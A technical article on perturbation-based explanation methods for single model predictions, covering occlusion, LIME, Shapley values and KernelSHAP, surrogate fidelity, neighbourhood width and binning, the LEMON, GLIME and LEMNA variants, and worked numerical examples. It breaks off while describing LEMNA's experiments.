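# Explaining single predictions by perturbation without assuming linear boundaries or independent features

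## How perturbation explains a single prediction

Perturbation-based explanation is a family of techniques for finding out why a machine-learning model produced its output for a single input. The techniques change or delete parts of the input, run the model on each changed copy, and infer from the new outputs which parts mattered. They belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make complex models' decisions understandable. They need only black-box access, meaning the analyst can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot see its internal weights.

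A local explanation accounts for one output, such as one patient's diagnosis. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ because a feature can matter a great deal on average but not at all for a particular patient. A local explanation is usually an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 local and global explanation methods and found that they all work by simulating the removal of features and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model output they use, and how they combine the effects of many removals into one number.

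Two papers gave the approach its present shape. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple linear model, called a linear surrogate, to the original model's outputs on perturbed inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which tied that kind of fit to a rule from game theory for dividing credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still treat the linear surrogate as the common language of the field. As usually run, LIME and SHAP rely on the simplifying assumptions that a linear model is good enough near the input and that each feature can be changed without regard to the others.

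### Masks and baseline values

Lundberg and Lee use a toy model small enough to check by hand. It computes a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 if the patient has exactly one symptom, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. These scores are medically odd but useful as an example. If a patient has both symptoms, the model outputs 2, and the problem is to determine how much of that 2 is due to the fever.

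A perturbation is any changed copy of this patient's record that is given to the model to see how the output changes. A deletion is a perturbation that treats a feature as absent. A mask is a list with a one for each feature kept and a zero for each feature deleted, so (1, 1) represents the patient as recorded and (0, 1) represents the same patient with the fever deleted.

Most models cannot accept a missing value, so another value, called the baseline value, has to take its place. For a yes-or-no symptom, "no" is the obvious choice. For a temperature of 39.4 °C, the baseline could be 37 °C, the average in the training data, the temperature of another patient chosen at random, or zero, which is far outside the range for living patients.

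Text works the same way, with words as the features. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) studied film-review sentences in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, including "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". This sentence has nine words, so a mask has nine entries and there are 512 possible masks. The mask with a zero in first place and ones elsewhere removes "skip", leaving "work to see it at the first opportunity".

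Many of these models are classifiers, which assign each input to a class. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another. If patients are plotted by temperature and heart rate, the boundary is the line, usually bent, that separates those the classifier labels ill from the rest.

### Deleting one feature at a time

The simplest method is occlusion: delete one feature, leave everything else alone, and record the change.

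$$\phi_i^{\text{occ}} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline value})$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one portion of an image after another with a grey square and watched how the classifier's output changed, to find out whether it was locating the object or using the surroundings. Li and colleagues applied the same idea to text, erasing one word at a time and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They tested a recurrent network that was state of the art for the task in 2016, and in the sentence about skipping work, the word "skip" scored −0.83. The negative score means the network was better at recognising the sentence as praise without the word, presumably because "skip" in a film review is usually a warning not to see the film.

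Occlusion needs only one extra model call per feature, but it tests each feature only with all the others in place. On the sickness score, deleting the fever raises the output from 2 to 5, so fever gets −3. Cough also gets −3. Together they add up to −6, although this patient's score is 2 points above that of a patient with no symptoms.

Redundancy causes a different failure. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it contains "superb" or "excellent", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so occlusion assigns zero to the only two words that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues observed this problem with decision trees. A greedy procedure that removed words one by one did badly at recovering the words the trees relied on, because changing a single feature often did not change the prediction.

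### LIME, step by step

LIME deletes features in random combinations, many at a time, and uses a regression to work out which ones mattered.

1. *Sample.* LIME draws a large number of masks. For each it picks at random how many features to keep, and then which.
2. *Query.* It turns each mask $z'$ back into a real input $z$ (a shortened sentence, an image with some patches greyed out) and records the model's output $f(z)$.
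3. *Weight.* Each perturbation gets a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original input, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The constant $\sigma$ is the neighbourhood width: it fixes how far from the input the perturbations still count.
4. *Fit.* LIME fits a linear model $g$ that predicts $f(z)$ from the mask. To keep the result short it first picks $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refits those $K$ by weighted least squares.
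5. *Read.* The coefficient of a feature is its attribution. A positive one counts towards the class in question, a negative one against it.

Written as a single objective, the explanation is

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $G$ is the class of simple models on offer and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, $\Omega$ is infinite as soon as $g$ uses more than $K$ words. Nothing in the objective requires $g$ to be linear. Ribeiro and colleagues mention decision trees and rule lists as members of $G$ and then settle on sparse linear models, with the warning that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

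The best-known demonstration of LIME used a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which revealed that the classifier was relying on message headers, a fault that the held-out accuracy did not show. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

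Ribeiro and colleagues used a more direct test of fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to use at most ten features on any input, then checked how many of those features appeared in the explanation. LIME recovered over 90% of them. This is decent evidence that LIME finds the right features when there are few of them, but weak evidence about the coefficients, because the test ignores their size and logistic regression is already close to linear.

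Numerical tables need some adjustment, since a temperature is not simply present or absent. LIME's default implementation first converts each numerical feature into discrete categories. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analysed a cleaner variant that skips this step, adds independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every feature, and fits an unweighted linear model. With enough samples, the slope for feature $i$ settles at

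$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}\bigl(f(a),a_i\bigr)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is the noisy copy of the input. They proved that this equals the model's gradient averaged over the noise. So a linear surrogate of this kind reports an average slope, and anything that cancels out in the averaging is lost.

The neighbourhood width can matter a lot. For example, we can fit a linear model with an intercept to all four masks of the sickness score, using the number of deleted features as the squared distance. With a very small $\sigma$, the fit depends almost entirely on the original and the single deletions, and both symptoms get a coefficient near −3, which is the occlusion result. With a very large $\sigma$, all four masks count equally and both symptoms get +1. The sign flips at a width of about 1.4. Both results are correct fits, because the score isn't linear and the best linear approximation depends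 on how the masks are weighted.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP avoids the choice of width by starting from a definition. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when it keeps the features in the set $S$ and the rest are deleted, and let $M$ be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature $i$, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, is

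$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to a set that lacks it. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features arrive in random order. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, gives the equivalent and more readable form: line the features up in every possible order, note how much each adds on arrival, and take the average.

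The patient's two symptoms can be added in only two orders. Adding fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding it second lowers the score from 5 to 2. Fever's attribution is the average of +5 and −3, which is 1. The same calculation gives cough 1, so this time the attributions add up to the score of 2.

Lundberg and Lee proved that among attributions that are linear in the mask, only Shapley values have three properties together: the attributions add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input gets nothing, and a feature's attribution does not go down if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present. They also asked 30 people to divide the credit for the sickness score, and the most common answer was closer to SHAP's than to LIME's. That shows that people find the split fair, but not that it describes a complicated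 model well.

The uniqueness theorem takes $v$ as given, but $v$ depends on the value that replaces a deleted feature. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With baseline values (0, 0), the Shapley values are ½ and ½. With baseline values (1, 0), they are 0 and 1, although the model and the prediction are the same.

The other difficulty is cost. The formula runs over every subset of features, and twenty features already have more than a million. KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's way round this. It fits the same sort of linear model as LIME,

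$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z_i$$

by weighted least squares over masks, with no complexity penalty and with the weight

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features that the mask keeps. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full one, so the fit has to pass through both exactly: $\phi_0$ equals the output with everything deleted, and all the coefficients together add up to $f(x)$. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), KernelSHAP appears as one case of a general recipe, in which one picks a class of simple models, a distribution of perturbations and a loss, and minimises the expected loss.

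Why does a regression return Shapley values? Setting the derivatives of the weighted error to zero, under those two constraints, leaves a formula for the gap between any two features:

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{M}{M-1}\sum_{z:\ z_i=1,\ z_j=0}\pi(z)\,\bigl[v(z)-v(z^{i\leftrightarrow j})\bigr]$$

Here $z^{i\leftrightarrow j}$ is the mask $z$ with $i$ deleted and $j$ put back. Substituting the weight gives each bracket the coefficient $|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!/(M-1)!$, where $S$ is the set of other features kept. Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same coefficient. The regression coefficients therefore have the same pairwise differences and the same total as the Shapley values, so the two are equal. For the patient, the fit minimises $\tfrac12(5-\phi_1)^2+\tfrac12(5-\phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1+\phi_2=2$, which gives $\phi_1=\phi_2=1$.

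These weights do not measure closeness to the input. With fifteen features, a mask that keeps just one has about 1,700 times the weight of a mask that keeps seven, and the same weight as a mask that keeps fourteen. The model does not have to be linear either, because the linear fit is only a way to compute the result, and it is exact if every mask is included. In practice KernelSHAP samples masks, and in Lundberg and Lee's experiments on decision trees it needed fewer model calls than sampling orders of arrival to reach similar accuracy.

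### Two measures of fidelity

Surrogate error is the average squared difference between the surrogate's output and the model's output on a set of perturbed inputs. It depends on which perturbations are included and how they are weighted, so two errors are comparable only if both match. Sarpong and Commey describe a closely related measure, infidelity, which compares the change in output that an attribution implies with the actual change. For the sickness score, one can read the errors directly.

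| Fever kept | Cough kept | Model's score | Linear fit, equal weights | KernelSHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The mean squared error is 4 for the equal-weights fit and 8 for KernelSHAP, although both give each symptom a coefficient of 1. KernelSHAP's coefficients are the exact Shapley values, but using them to predict the model's output for a patient with fever alone gives an error of 4 points out of 5.

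The deletion test needs a ranking of features but no surrogate. It deletes the highest-ranked features and measures how far the model's score falls, either after a fixed number of deletions or by the area under the whole deletion curve. A steep early fall counts in favour of the attribution. Exact Shapley values can also do badly on this test. The two symptoms tie for first place with positive attributions, yet deleting either one *raises* the score. A fall doesn't always support the attribution, because deleting features may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the score.

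### Curvature, interaction and dependence

People often run three things together under the complaint that a model is "too complex for LIME".

A model's response to a single feature is curved when the effect of raising that feature by one unit depends on its current value. Suppose risk grows with the square of the distance from a body temperature of 37 °C. For a patient at exactly 37 °C, Gaussian perturbations fall equally often above and below that temperature, so the slopes on the two sides cancel and a linear surrogate gives temperature a coefficient of zero.

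Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value or presence of the other. For example, fever adds 5 to the sickness score of a patient without a cough but subtracts 3 from the score of a patient with one. Features can interact even if the output is linear in each one when the other is held fixed, as in $x_1x_2$.

Two features are statistically dependent when the value of one carries information about the other. This dependence is a property of the data, whatever model is trained on them. For example, body weight and body-mass index are dependent in any hospital's records. A model that simply adds the two has no interaction or curvature, but its inputs are still dependent.

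A linear surrogate leaves out the model's curvature and interactions. If the perturbations shift numerical values, both add to the surrogate's error. If the perturbations are masks, only interactions can add to the error, because each feature has just two states and a line can always fit two points. Masking can't reveal curvature because it never tests the model at values between 39.4 °C and the baseline. A richer surrogate, such as LEMNA's mixture of linear models, can capture some of what a single linear model misses.

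Sampling features independently ignores the dependence between them. It can produce a patient who is 1.80 m tall, weighs 50 kg and has a body-mass index of 40, which is arithmetically impossible. Such an input is off-distribution, meaning unlike any in the training data, so the model can only extrapolate.

Lundberg and Lee make both simplifications, one after the other, in their derivation. They define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the features kept. They then approximate it by drawing values for the deleted features without regard to the ones kept, which is exact if the features are independent. A further shortcut replaces the deleted features with their averages and calls the model once, which is exact if the model is also linear. This shortcut fails for the squared temperature risk, which averages 1 over two patients at 36 and 38 °C but is 0 at their average temperature. KernelSHAP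 usually uses only the independence approximation, called marginal replacement. Conditional replacement instead fills in values that are likely given the features kept.

Some predictions need both a surrogate that can fit a curve and replacement values that don't create impossible patients, because neither repair fixes the problem the other addresses. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and the model computes their product. The Shapley calculation at (1, 1) with zero baselines then needs the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which, as Sarpong and Commey point out, lie outside the data. Another model could match this one on every training record and return any values at those two points, and its attributions would change accordingly.

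## When a linear surrogate misdescribes the model

A linear surrogate gives each feature a single slope. If the model is curved, that slope is an average over the neighbourhood, so it depends on the neighbourhood's width. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) warns that LIME's explanation can therefore miss a non-linear relation between a feature and the outcome. Narrowing the neighbourhood reduces this loss for some model shapes but not others.

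### What the fitted slope measures

Suppose the model is $f(x)=x^3$ and the input is $x=0$. In the Gaussian variant of LIME that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, if the noisy copies $a$ of the input have standard deviation $s$, the slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a^3,a)}{s^2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^4]}{s^2}=\frac{3s^4}{s^2}=3s^2$$

So the fitted slope is 0.03 at $s=0.1$ and 3 at $s=1$, but the true derivative is 0. With a slope of 3, the wider fit implies that raising $x$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, when the actual increase is 0.001. The fit is also inaccurate for larger changes. It implies that raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3, when the actual increase is 1. The slope is this steep because of a few distant samples, such as those near $x=2$, where the output is 8.

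Narrowing the neighbourhood corrects the fitted slope, but one can't tell this from R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the line accounts for. At $x=0$, R² is 60% at every width because the cube has no linear trend there. At $x=1$, where the derivative is 3, the fitted slope is $3+3s^2$, and R² rises from 60% at $s=1$ to 98% at $s=0.1$.

The second example is a classifier that outputs 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. At $x=0$, samples $a$ and $-a$ are equally likely and give the same output, so the covariance and the slope are zero at every width. Yet moving $x$ by more than 1 in either direction changes the class. The slope misses this effect because it is the same in both directions.

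### The link with smoothed gradients

An average slope is sometimes what an analyst wants. The gradient of a neural network can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so its value at a single point may not mean much. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, deals with this by adding noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. Agarwal and colleagues proved their equivalence between SmoothGrad and the perturbation fit with Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables:

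$$\operatorname{cov}(a,f(a))=\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the regression slopes on the left and the average gradient on the right. This agrees with the cube example, where the gradient $3a^2$ averages to $3s^2$. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) includes both methods in a more general framework, in which the ordinary gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as the width goes to zero.

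Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the explanations of two inputs differ by at most the distance between the inputs times $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's largest gradient. Halving the width $\sigma$ doubles this bound, so the stability guarantee weakens as the fit becomes more local. But in their experiments, smaller variances made both methods converge faster and remain robust with fewer samples, so the bound is too loose to determine how narrow the neighbourhood should be.

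The equivalence holds only if the model has no jumps. The interval classifier's gradient is zero everywhere except at its two edges, where it is undefined, so SmoothGrad gives zero for every input and every width. A perturbation fit at $x=0.5$ with $s=0.5$ gives a slope of −0.48, because some samples cross the edge at 1. Perturbation fits can therefore detect effects that gradients miss in random forests, which are also piecewise constant.

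*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients on masked images resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel, a patch of the image that LIME treats as one feature. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image to the real one and multiply it by the difference between the two. So for masked images, the average covers a path to the baseline, much of which may be far from the input.

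### What LIME's bins change

By default, LIME for tabular data divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a Gaussian cut off at the bin's edges. The surrogate then receives only a one or a zero for each feature, with one meaning that the sampled value falls in the same bin as the input's value.

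Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived the coefficients that this procedure approaches with many samples. When the width is large, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ in the input's bin}]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\Bigr)$$

where $p$ is the number of bins. This simplifies to the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it.

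Binning the input lets LIME explain the interval classifier. If the training data are uniform between −2 and 2, the bins meet at −1, 0 and 1. For an input at 0.1, the average output is 1 inside its bin and ⅓ across the other three, so the coefficient is ⅔. This correctly shows that a value between 0 and 1 counts towards "yes", which no slope at the centre could show.

But binning can hide a feature's effect even when the model is linear. If the input is in the middle bin of an odd number of bins, the values above and below that bin balance, so the model's average output is the same outside the bin as inside it. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with ten features spread uniformly between −10 and 10. For the same model and input, the coefficients were clearly non-zero with four bins per feature and all close to zero with five.

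The width can cause a similar failure. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a simplified version of LIME that weights samples by their true distance from the input. They applied it to the model $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$, which ignores eight other features. At a width of 1, the ignored features got coefficients of about zero, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ got 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ disappeared while that of $x_1$ remained.

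The centre of the weighted samples lies between the data's average and the input, and moves towards the input as the width shrinks. At one particular width it reaches the middle of the input's bin. A linear function then has the same average inside and outside the bin, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg concluded that users shouldn't read much into the size of the coefficients. They also proved that the surrogate's error at the input itself generally stays above zero however many samples one takes.

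LIME's default weights don't have this fault, because they depend on how many features have changed bins and not on the distance within a bin. For a linear model, the coefficients then don't depend on the width. But for a non-linear model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that changed sign as the width grew. Counting bins also creates errors when LIME explains decision trees. If a tree's output is flat around the input but has a bump far away along one axis, the bump can differ from the input in just one feature's bin, so it counts as near and produces a large coefficient. Bumps are less likely to line up with the input this way as the number of features grows.

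### How local is the default?

LIME's default width for tables is $\sigma = 0.75\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of features. (The two papers by Garreau and von Luxburg give it as $0.75M$ and $\sqrt{0.75M}$; the second is close to this value for any $M$.) A sample that differs from the input in $k$ bins gets the weight $\exp(-k/2\sigma^2)$. If it differs in every bin, then $k=M$ and the weight is $\exp(-1/1.125)$, or 0.41, so it still counts 41% as much as a sample that matches the input in every bin, whatever the number of features.

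Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, say that the default width can't be considered truly local. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory, because in their experiments the coefficients shrank to zero at small widths and could change sign at intermediate ones. I don't think these positions conflict, because the default gives stable coefficients, but they describe something close to the model's overall behaviour.

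In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents and plotted the boundary of LIME's surrogate for three inputs. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each input. For one input, the nearby boundary seemed to have a negative slope, but LIME's line had a positive one.

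Their remedy is to sample around the boundary instead of around the input. The method searches outwards from the input in growing spheres until it finds a point that the model assigns to the other class. It then draws samples uniformly in a ball around that point and fits the linear surrogate to them. They measured how well the surrogate separated the model's two classes in a small ball around the original input, using AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

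| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, width tuned per dataset | Samples around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the width was nearly enough on the two-dimensional data, but it made little difference on the four real datasets, where moving the samples helped much more. All the models were random forests.

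This comparison probably doesn't use LIME as most people run it. *bLIMEy* (2019) criticises an earlier attempt to give LIME a local sampler for switching off the bins in its experiments, which makes the two methods incomparable. The slanted lines that Laugel and colleagues plotted imply that they didn't use bins either, since a surrogate that receives only the bin each value falls in can't produce a slanted boundary.

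Sampling around the boundary shows how the model behaves there, not around the input. For the interval classifier at $x=0$, uniform samples within 0.3 of the edge at 1 give a slope of −2.5, while the same sampling around the equally close edge at −1 gives +2.5. Each slope describes a real way to change the class, but the method returns only one of them.

### Drawing the samples from the neighbourhood itself

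*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys LIME's variants, some of which keep the linear surrogate and change only the sampling. Collaris and colleagues introduced one of these, LEMON, in 2023. LIME draws samples across the whole feature space and gives distant ones little weight, so when the kernel width is small, most samples barely affect the surrogate. LEMON draws its samples inside a ball around the input.

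1. It draws a vector of independent Gaussian numbers and scales it to length 1, which gives a direction with no preference for any axis.
2. It draws a distance $r$ from the distribution

$$F(r)=\frac{\int_0^r K(t)\,t^{M-1}\,dt}{\int_0^{r_{\max}}K(t)\,t^{M-1}\,dt}$$

where $K$ is the weight that LIME would have given to a sample at distance $t$. The factor $t^{M-1}$ is there because a shell has more room the further out it is.

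3. It moves that distance from the input in the chosen direction.

The samples already follow the desired weighting, so the regression can weight them equally. However, a typical sample can be much farther from the input than the kernel width. With a Gaussian kernel and 13 features, a width of 0.5 puts a typical sample about 1.8 from the input. Tan and colleagues noticed this in GLIME, whose explanations were most accurate in neighbourhoods with a radius larger than the width.

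Shrestha and colleagues used LEMON as a baseline for HF-LIME, their method with a non-linear surrogate. They tested five datasets, three model types and six widths, and measured the root-mean-square error between surrogate and model on 50,000 samples near each input. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's on average.

This is decent evidence that sampling matters, but it probably overstates the gain. The test samples came from the same kind of distribution as LEMON's training samples, which gives LEMON an advantage. Some of LIME's errors are also strangely high, reaching 0.848 on the wine data with a naive Bayes classifier at a width of 4. The outputs are probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5. LIME's surrogate must have been extrapolating badly or using features on a different scale, and neither problem is inherent to a linear fit.

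GLIME makes a similar change for images. Ribeiro and colleagues had argued that the weights make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but Tan and colleagues found that the weights make it unstable. LIME's default width for images is 0.25. With 20 superpixels, a sample that keeps half of them gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and a sample that loses just one gets about $10^{-7}$. Only about two samples in 100,000 lose at most one superpixel. The weighted errors are therefore so small that the ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero, dominates the fit.

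GLIME-Binomial builds LIME's weights into the sampling by keeping each superpixel with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. It converges to the same explanation as LIME but needs fewer samples. GLIME-Gauss changes what the explanation means, because it adds Gaussian noise to the input and needs no baseline value.

Tan and colleagues tested these methods in 2023 on 100 ImageNet images with two image classifiers, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer. For each method, they compared the top 20 superpixels across ten random seeds. At the default width, LIME's lists overlapped by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with over 2,000 samples, while both GLIME variants gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples. LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and GLIME's was higher throughout.

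I would not put much weight on GLIME-Binomial's stability at the default width. By its formula, each sample at that width has about a one in nine million chance of deleting a given superpixel. With 40 superpixels and 2,048 samples, only about one run in a hundred would delete anything. The other runs would use identical copies of the image, which produce a very stable ranking that contains no information. At larger widths, where deletions are common, GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME, which is better evidence of its stability.

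Tan and colleagues also had people rate the explanations from 1 to 5 in two experiments with ten participants each. In the first, where the classifier was right, participants rated how well the explanations matched their intuition, and GLIME scored 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. In the second, where the classifier was wrong, they rated how helpful the explanations seemed, and GLIME scored 3.42 against 2.33. Neither rating measures fidelity to the classifier, which need not share the participants' intuition.

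### Steps and deleted words

Narrowing the neighbourhood makes a linear surrogate more accurate for a smooth model, but not at a step. A smooth model's distance from its tangent line grows with the square of the distance from the input, so halving the width $s$ cuts the surrogate's error to about a quarter. At $x=1$, the edge of the interval classifier, half the samples fall on each side however narrow the neighbourhood is. The surrogate's slope is −0.8 at $s=0.5$, −4 at $s=0.1$ and −40 at $s=0.01$, while its root-mean-square error stays at 0.30.

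Away from the edge, at $x=0.5$, the slope is practically zero when $s=0.1$ because almost no sample reaches the edge. It is −0.48 at $s=0.5$ and shrinks to −0.003 at $s=5$, where most samples lie outside the interval on one side or the other.

Each tree in a random forest divides the inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same output. The forest averages the trees, so its output also changes in steps. The errors that Shrestha and colleagues report for LEMON are consistent with this structure.

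| Dataset | Model | Error at default width | Error at width 0.1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Naive Bayes | 0.303 | 0.003 | 101-fold |
| Wine | Neural network | 0.273 | 0.007 | 39-fold |
| Wine | Random forest | 0.124 | 0.018 | 7-fold |
| Diabetes | Naive Bayes | 0.257 | 0.016 | 16-fold |
| Diabetes | Neural network | 0.145 | 0.015 | 10-fold |
| Diabetes | Random forest | 0.100 | 0.036 | 3-fold |

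On both datasets, narrowing the neighbourhood reduced the surrogate's error far more for the two smoother models than for the forest. A smaller error for the forest does not necessarily mean a better explanation, because a surrogate with all its slopes at zero has no error but explains nothing when the neighbourhood lies entirely inside one box.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues against assuming one right level of locality and proposes examining a range of levels. That would help at $x=0.5$, where the three slopes together suggest that the model is flat nearby and drops at slightly larger $x$, but not at $x=0$, where the slope is zero at every width.

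Deleting words doesn't allow a narrow neighbourhood, because the smallest possible perturbation removes a whole word, whereas a pixel can change slightly in brightness. Shrinking the neighbourhood's width only returns the fit to occlusion, which misses redundant words such as "superb" and "excellent". Deleting superpixels causes much the same problem. Tan and colleagues found that the distance between LIME's masked images and the originals was typically about 70% of the original's length as a vector of pixel values.

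LIME can still be useful for text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derived LIME's coefficients for large numbers of samples and found them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. When a linear surrogate fails on text, the cause is interaction between words, and changing the kernel width only changes which combinations of words count most in the fit.

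## Mixtures of linear models and grouped features: LEMNA

Machine code poses the same problem for LIME as text does, because the effect of a byte depends on the bytes around it and the smallest deletion removes a whole byte. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed *LEMNA* (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation) for such data, aiming to drop both of LIME's assumptions, the linear surrogate and the independent features.

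LEMNA was designed for computer security, where classifiers detect malware or help analysts take programs apart. Many of these classifiers are recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry information forward, so their output depends on combinations of neighbouring elements. Mistakes in an explanation also do more harm in this field. One wrongly highlighted byte can lead an analyst to misread the code, whereas a few wrongly highlighted pixels at the edge of an orange matter little.

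### The mixture and the fused lasso

LEMNA replaces LIME's single linear model with a mixture of $K$ linear models:

$$y_i\sim\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,N(\beta_k\cdot x_i,\ \sigma_k^2)$$

Here $x_i$ is a perturbed copy of the input and $y_i$ is the classifier's output for it. Each component $k$ has its own coefficients $\beta_k$, error variance $\sigma_k^2$ and mixing weight $\pi_k$, and the mixing weights add up to 1. The formula models each output as the value of one of the $K$ linear models plus noise, where model $k$ is chosen with probability $\pi_k$.

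LEMNA also limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ. This constraint is the fused lasso, which statisticians introduced in 2005:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{M}|\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}|\le S$$

A small $S$ pushes neighbouring features towards the same coefficient, so the model treats them as groups. A large $S$ has no effect. Guo and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a vacuum cleaner "not worth the price". They expect the constraint to make LEMNA highlight the whole phrase instead of "not" alone, which doesn't reliably indicate sentiment because it also occurs in phrases such as "not bad".

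To fit the mixture, LEMNA has to estimate both the coefficients of each component and which samples belong to it, and each estimate depends on the other. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between the two.

1. *Sample.* LEMNA makes $N$ copies of the input and deletes a random subset of features from each, as LIME does.
2. *Query.* It records the classifier's output for every copy.
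3. *Assign.* Starting from a guess at all the parameters, it computes how far each sample belongs to each component:

$$\hat z_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\,N(y_i\mid\beta_k\cdot x_i,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\pi_l\,N(y_i\mid\beta_l\cdot x_i,\sigma_l^2)}$$

4. *Refit.* It refits each component's coefficients to the samples assigned to it, under the fused lasso constraint. The new $\pi_k$ is the average of $\hat z_{ik}$ over all samples, and the new $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's weighted average squared error.
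5. *Repeat* steps 3 and 4 until the parameters settle.
6. *Choose.* It picks the component that best approximates the decision boundary near the input, and ranks the features by that component's coefficients.

Unlike LIME's objective, LEMNA's doesn't give more weight to samples close to the input, so LEMNA has no neighbourhood width. Apart from the sampling, only the choice of mixture component can make the explanation local.

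### The two tasks and the surrogate's error

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two tasks. The first was finding where functions start in compiled programs, which don't mark these positions. They compiled 2,200 programs at four optimisation levels, from O0 to O3, with higher levels producing more varied code. For each level they trained a recurrent network that takes sequences of up to 200 bytes, with each byte as a feature. The network reads each sequence in both directions and labels every byte as a function start or not.

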